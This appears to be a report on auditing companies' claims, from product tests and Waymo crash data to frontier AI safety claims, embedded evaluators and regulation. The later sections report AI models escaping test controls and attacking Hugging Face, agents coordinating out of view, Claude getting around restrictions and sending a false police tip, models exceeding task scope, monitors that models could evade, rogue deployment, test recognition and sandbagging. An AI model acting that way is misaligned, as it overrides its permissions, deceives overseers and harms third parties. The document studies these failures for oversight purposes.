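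Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Publishing the contract would also let readers see whether the company could suppress a bad result. A public register of audits, with an entry made before each one starts, would more directly reveal audits that a company commissioned but didn't publish.

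### NIST's standing test and IntelliVision

Some tests avoid these problems because the vendor doesn't choose the tester or negotiate the terms. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing evaluation of face recognition software. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them all on its own images and publishes the results. A buyer can compare products on the same test, and a regulator can look up a vendor's results years later.

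The FTC challenged IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market, because its algorithms weren't in NIST's top 100.

The ranking is much less useful for judging IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias". A product outside the top 100 could be equally accurate for every group, and the most accurate product could still make more mistakes for women than for men. In its announcement, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for the claim, which is weaker than alleging that the software was biased. A literal "zero" is implausible for any face recognition product, but the verdict should rest on measured differences between groups.

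No test that NIST could run on the algorithm would have checked a third claim, that IntelliVision had trained its software on millions of faces. According to Faegre Drinker, the FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Checking the claim required access to the company's records or its answers to questions about them.

Standing tests also have weaknesses. Vendors can withhold an algorithm, or submit a different one from the one they sell, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. They may also tune their products to a test that stays the same for years.

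### Crash reports and Waymo's 82 percent

Regulators can also require companies to report failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, requires companies with automated vehicles to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Anyone can use the published reports to examine a company's safety claims.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, counting crashes that were someone else's fault, and its benchmark for human drivers is 3.77:

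1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) = 0.82

Most of the judgement calls are in the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo starts with police records from where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo must report injury crashes that many drivers wouldn't, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

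Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the data others would need to repeat the calculation. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published a separate study. Its researchers went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

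| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to the end of 2024 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Who classified the crashes | Waymo | IIHS |
| Who counted the miles | Waymo | Waymo |
| Allowance for crashes people don't report | Raised the human rate | Left out Waymo crashes that people wouldn't report |

The two results are close even though the researchers handled unreported crashes in opposite ways, so Waymo's figure is less likely to be a product of its method. However, only 64 driverless Waymo crashes of any kind met IIHS's standard, so the 81% figure has a wide margin of error. The reduction for all crashes, including those without injuries, was 68%.

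The IIHS study isn't fully independent of Waymo. Companies write their own crash reports, and the law doesn't require them to report their mileage, so IIHS had to use the figures that Waymo volunteers. An error there would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction would be 79% instead of 81%. It would have to have overstated them more than fivefold for the advantage to disappear. (Waymo's website quotes an IIHS official under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but the quotation only praises the company for releasing data.)

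Waymo's claim is therefore confirmed for the years IIHS studied. About 220 million of the 271 million miles came later, and no outsider appears to have repeated the analysis for those. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk and drowsy ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate crash rates for such drivers.

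IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company, because none of them published their driverless mileage. If one of them made a claim like Waymo's, it would be untestable. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential. Requiring companies to report their miles along with their crashes would be an inexpensive improvement.

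### The case for auditors the company pays

Public tests and incident reports work best when many products do the same job, or when failures are easy to see. Checking other claims requires an auditor to spend weeks inside the company, and there are good arguments for letting the company pay for that work.

An outside auditor has a lot to learn about a complex AI system. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for retraining a model, and an auditor who gets those settings from the company can start testing much sooner. An auditor who returns to the same company each year also doesn't have to relearn everything. Duflo and colleagues accept this point for financial audits, where they think it may be better to assign an auditor for several years at a time.

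Speed matters in an audit because AI products change often. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise, staff and agility. Confidentiality is manageable, since companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under contract. It seems fairer for the company that profits from the product to pay for the audit than for taxpayers to.

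Auditors also have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to be a stronger check on auditors in markets with a few large audit firms, but point out that the recent history of US financial auditing and credit ratings shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Most of these arguments support having the company pay for the audit, but not letting it choose the auditor. Gujarat has since separated payment from selection. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes how, from 2015, the state's software assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories paid a fixed cost. AI companies could pay into a similar scheme that uses auditors a regulator has already vetted for skill and security. There may be too few qualified auditors for this now, and a company could reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor.

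Spot checks would be easier to introduce, because a regulator could re-test a random sample of AI audits without changing who hires or pays the auditors. In Gujarat, audit firms reported more accurately after engineers had re-measured pollution at one of their clients, even at factories that still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they doubt that spot checks would do much alone, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

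## Frontier developers' safety claims and who has checked them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety claims in risk reports and in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model and its safeguards. Outsiders can check few of these claims through the public product. Some developers have given a few evaluators access to unreleased models or internal records, and some of the results are public.

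### Four kinds of safety claim

Most of the claims fall into one of four kinds:

- The model lacks a dangerous ability. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which says that AI was making the company's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- The safeguards resist misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards.
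- The model behaves as intended. OpenAI praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries", according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.
- The company follows its own safety rules. In Astra's system card, OpenAI lists "universal monitoring" of the model's work and an alignment test that can block internal use.

An outsider can measure an ability by giving the model a task, if the developer switches off any safeguards that would make it refuse. Testing safeguards means attacking the product, which many terms of service forbid. An outsider usually needs access inside the company to judge how a model behaves during training or whether the company follows its own rules.

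### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI sets out two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". In August 2026 it wrote that it couldn't rule out "Critical" for Astra, and the next month it released Astra as its first model rated "Critical".

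The rating is a claim that the model is dangerous. It may worry regulators, but it also advertises the model's capabilities, so it needs checking as much as a reassuring claim does.

The strongest outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

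The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The test fits the second definition fairly well, but the network was simulated and undefended, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Still, 12 successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

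An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The model evaded detection in only 52% of the relevant challenges, compared with 51% for Sol. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and Zero Energy had no defenders to evade. The rating counts as confirmed for simulated networks like Zero Energy, but the evidence on defended networks is weaker.

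Testing also supported Sol's "High" rating. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, even though the test had no defenders and was therefore easier than a real attack. This is some of the better evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it isn't proof. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate of about 22%, and a tester with better software or a larger budget might get better results.

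The institute tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what the models can do, but it doesn't show how much of that ability a member of the public could use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

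### Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research

If AI does most of a developer's research, its models could improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic has therefore set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about this risk twice in 2026.

The first review covered a February report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was low. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. It then wrote an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. A reader of the public report couldn't have done the same review, because METR's reviewers had, according to the METR update, read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, seen a draft of an internal review and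 received answers to more than two dozen questions.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public and private reports differed in tone about the speed-up. The public report put it at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that the private report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is less than 2, but a reader of the public report would assume a larger margin.

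METR also made its own estimate for October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

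METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up due to AI alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

The same calculation gives 1.24 if the overall figure is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. That range includes 2, so METR's figures can't show whether Anthropic was above or below 2, even if the 80% is correct. The uncertainty comes partly from the choice of index. METR got a growth rate of 1.9 times the earlier one from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

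The public can check even less, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since competitors would want details of how a company trains its models faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a list of what it had and hadn't been able to discuss.

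A review of largely confidential evidence confirmed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low, though such a review is weaker confirmation than a new test. The claim about the factor of 2 is untestable for now, because the outsiders with the best access couldn't settle it and nobody else can see most of the evidence they saw.

### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol on the same tests. The share of successful jailbreak attempts therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of almost four-fifths.

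The remaining 8.5% could still matter to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51). Attempts aren't independent, so this estimate could be too low, because an attacker would repeat whatever came closest to working, or too high, because OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them. It is also unclear how the requests in OpenAI's tests compare with those of real attackers.

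OpenAI chose and ran the tests itself, so outsiders can't verify the 91.5% figure. OpenAI says its programme included external jailbreak testing, but that statement isn't a published result from the testers. The AI Security Institute's December test can't verify the figure either, because it was run with the safeguards in question switched off. In a useful check, an outside team would attack the public version with its own methods and report how many hours it took to get past the safeguards.

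Developers also need safeguards against their own models, such as monitors that watch what AI agents do on company systems. In early 2026, METR examined these safeguards at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic found that some cloud jobs were not monitored and that the models could easily get past some monitors.

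The same report found that models at all four companies could have begun a small "rogue deployment", meaning they could have started running without permission, but were too bad at key parts of the job to do meaningful damage. The finding about damage is probably out of date, because it dates from the spring and the AI Security Institute describes a rapid advance in cyber ability since April.

### Whether models behave as intended

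The hardest claims to check are about how a model behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. A developer can observe the model in situations that invite misbehaviour, but the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model works against the company's interests in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, METR judged the risk low but worried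 about evaluation awareness and undetected misbehaviour.

METR's review supports Anthropic's conclusion for that model, though less firmly than "low risk" might suggest. METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but it couldn't rule out behaviour that didn't show up in that evidence. More tests of the same kind add little if a model can tell when it is being tested.

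OpenAI's claim that Astra respects task boundaries has met more direct opposition. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, reports that independent tests found the model exceeding the scope of its tasks, including by attempting attacks on people who maintain open-source software. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the story. OpenAI's claim was also about good conduct in general, and a few violations don't show that Astra is worse than its predecessor. The claim counts as narrowed because the model stays within bounds in many settings, but outsiders have found some where it doesn't.

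The most serious failure so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during the company's own cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved.

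*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack, and that members of Congress demanded action. Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment. The two incidents contradict any claim that those test environments could contain the models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, of a finished model shortly before release, couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator that sells this kind of expertise, but the point about timing holds, because testing a later version of a model can't show what an earlier version did.

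### Scoring companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management.

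Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These percentages measure how much a document promises by the standards of much older industries, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, or badly while being careful. The researchers acknowledge this and that the scoring is subjective. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than either number alone. An unrealistic standard can't explain it, because each of the practices behind the 54% was already in use by at least one developer.

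The wording of the frameworks matters most for checking compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. An auditor can't show that a company broke a rule it only said it might follow. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some commitments had also weakened between versions of a framework without a clear explanation.

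Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised an outside review of the company's compliance, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran a required test on time and sent the results to the right people without judging whether the test could detect the danger. New York's hiring law has a similar gap, since an employer can comply by publishing a terrible result. METR goes further in its reviews of the risk reports because it judges the reports' argument.

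OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it monitors all of its models' work. Somebody inside the company could confirm whether this is true, but no outsider appears to have published an answer. Two of the evaluators that OpenAI has since let in plan to examine parts of the claim.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of embedded assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

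Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto what METR publishes. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, also work with the company but have less access and narrower rights to publish.

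On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ from one another:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed.
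- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, starting in early December.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

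| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessors see | Close to what an employee sees | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Yes | At least one, but they can't publish results about it |
| What the company can redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
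| Can they say that redactions affected their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First report | November 2026 | None yet | None yet |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for something, Apollo Research can say so.

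Transluce's terms give OpenAI the most control. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

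Altman had promised employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI has therefore not yet kept the promise, at least for this assessor, although Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Anthropic kept its own promise within about a month.

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on November 5, is the closest thing to a first report from any of these arrangements, though work on it began in August, two months before the announcement. METR's staff had enough access to question a figure in Anthropic's risk report, which shows how useful such access can be. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that had persuaded them, which shows how little of it may reach the public.

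Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

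The complaint about authority is hard to dispute, since METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything. The complaint about closeness is fair as a warning, but METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured auditor. It found that one Anthropic report failed to support its conclusion, and that another may have missed a threshold the company had already crossed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of its models, and Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though unpaid assessors still depend on the companies for access.

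Even a fully independent assessor has to rely on the company's own records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they consider currently infeasible.

### What companies have disclosed against their own interest

Some of the most damaging evidence about frontier models has come from their developers. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

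In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

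Outsiders could have found very little of this without help:

| Event | What outsiders could see | What only the developer could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Signs of an intrusion | The models' instructions, reasoning and messages to one another |
| Claude acts on real websites | Odd traffic, or a false tip that looks like spam | That Claude was responsible, and how often it had happened |
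| GPT-6.1 Astra fails alignment tests | A missed release date, at most | The model and its test results |

METR has since published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Outside investigators can therefore add to what is known about an incident once the developer has admitted it and opened its records.

Disclosures like these are more believable than favourable claims, for the same reason that the Norwegian students' poor scores for their own detector were. But they can also serve the company. OpenAI shelved a model, which showed customers and regulators that its tests could stop a release, and Anthropic reported its problem together with the fix. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents went undetected or undisclosed, so a developer that reports more of them isn't necessarily less safe than one that reports none.

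### Claims that now carry legal risk

California's SB 53, the law most directly aimed at these claims, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they follow their framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

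SB 53 gives a company's lawyers reason to prefer a vague framework. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development, rather than promising to pause at a measured level of risk, has made no promise it can break. The law could still apply to specific factual statements, such as OpenAI's claim to monitor all of Astra's work, if they concerned catastrophic risk and were false.

The FTC can reach a wider range of claims, because Section 5 covers any material statement to customers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations at both companies. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena could give the agency the test records behind a figure like 91.5%, which academics can't get, though it doesn't mean that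 the FTC has found a false claim. If the FTC treated the 91.5% figure as an objective advertising claim, the substantiation rule would apply.

In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments.

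The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts companies' internal tests outside the European Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model that a company sells but might have no power over the tests in which the worst known failures occurred.

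## Whether lessons from product audits carry over to frontier safety

The main reason to expect lessons from product audits to apply to frontier developers is that these developers have similar incentives to other vendors. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has to judge whether its own model is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market share. The company may then press its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early.

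Frontier developers also control what outsiders see. Evolv kept its scanner's knife results out of the public report, and Anthropic, for a better reason, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In both fields, tests can differ from real use. Workado's detector was trained on research abstracts, but customers used it on marketing copy. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no defenders, unlike many real ones.

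According to Brundage and colleagues, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in some frontier models before release, and developers then fixed them. But frontier safety claims differ from most product claims in ways that limit what an audit can establish.

### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Many product failures are common enough to count. Evolv's scanner missed knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs, so a small test was enough to expose the problem. A frontier developer's most important claims concern events that should almost never happen, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

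Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, testers set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass all 300 about 74% of the time. The table shows how the number of trials grows and what they would cost at $50 each, which is about the computing cost of the fastest successful attack on the institute's simulated network.

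| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $150 million |

If one trial failed, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials. Even that rate may be too high, since a model that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

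The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, the 300 trials may provide little more information than 30 independent ones. The failure rate across new scenarios could then be close to 10%.

It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which isn't true when someone is attacking the model. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who tried three million random prompts would find no failures 97% of the time, and could correctly report a rate below one in a million for random prompts. But an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it and share it with others, so the failure rate for them could be close to 100%.

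Testers can instead measure how long a skilled team takes to break the safeguards. This gives an upper limit on the effort needed, because a better team might be faster.

Auditors of rare failures therefore need evidence other than clean trials. Stelling and colleagues describe the "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument is usually that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful act. An auditor can examine each argument separately. The argument from lack of ability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra's cyber abilities, which the company rates "Critical".

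### Models that recognise a test

A weapons scanner works the same way whether a tester or an attacker is carrying the knife, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Newer models may be better at it.

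A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but if its behaviour does change, the 3/n calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, only 60 of 300 trials could show the misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none in all 300 is 55%, compared with 5% if it recognised no tests.

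The same problem affects tests of ability. Stelling and colleagues warn that a model might hide a dangerous capability, a behavior researchers call "sandbagging". A failed attempt at a dangerous task is then weaker evidence that the model can't do it.

A model that can recognize tests may behave differently once released, even if the released model is identical to the tested one. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model is only a loose parallel, because Chatbot Arena's voters rated a different version from the one customers got. An auditor could have found that mismatch by comparing the two versions. Auditors can reduce the problem of test recognition by studying records of the model's ordinary work, but those records can't show how it would act in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

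### Short-lived models and irreversible harm

Frontier models also change too quickly for slow audits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm appeared about four years after the alarm launched, and it was still useful because many hospitals kept using the original version. A four-year study of Astra would be mainly of historical interest.

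Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by auditing different things on different schedules. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. This shifts more of the audit to the company, which changes more slowly than its models. The approach is sensible, but a well-run company could still train a dangerous model.

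The sepsis alarm also shows how product audits usually help. Hospitals used a weak product, researchers measured its flaws, and Epic released a better one. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries also learned from accidents, but that some AI harms could be irreversible or global. Nobody could use the results of such a failure to improve the next version.

Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can warn developers about weak controls, but developers can't use them to estimate a failure rate for catastrophes that have never happened. The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for audits before release, and also before internal use, since the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

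### Findings that developers publish against themselves

Unlike most product vendors, frontier developers sometimes publish damaging findings about their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites, whereas Evolv's executives deleted their scanner's score for knives from a draft. Auditors can use such published findings to decide what to examine.

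Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily can stop doing so. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents that both companies disclosed, and other developers may decide it is safer to say nothing. New York employers have a similar reason to withhold bad audit results. A legal duty to report incidents would make disclosure depend less on goodwill, but regulators would still need a way to find unreported incidents.

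### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

The product record says more about how to organise a frontier audit than about how to measure rare failures. A company that chooses, pays and edits its auditor can distort the result whatever it sells. Brundage and colleagues' plan deals with many of these problems. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

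| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
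| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust and examines the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company that set out to deceive an AAL-2 auditor might therefore succeed. The work of METR's team at Anthropic, which began after the paper appeared, seems to partly meet AAL-2, since its staff have interviewed employees and questioned numbers in the company's private report.

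To protect auditors' independence, the plan would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and impose a cooling-off period on people moving between auditing and the industry. The table matches several of the proposals with failures in the product record. The last column is a judgement about how much each proposal would have helped.

| Failure | Proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
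| Evolv paid for a test, edited the report and called it independent | Disclose payments; let companies correct facts but not influence conclusions | Would have exposed the payment and ruled out the worst edits |
| New York employers choose their own auditors | Standard terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor | Helpful, but weaker than assigning auditors at random |
| pymetrics' auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule | Let auditors set their own criteria and widen the scope | Might have led them to examine real applicants |
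| HireVue overstated what its audit covered | Standard reports that give the scope and level of assurance | Makes overstatement easier to spot |
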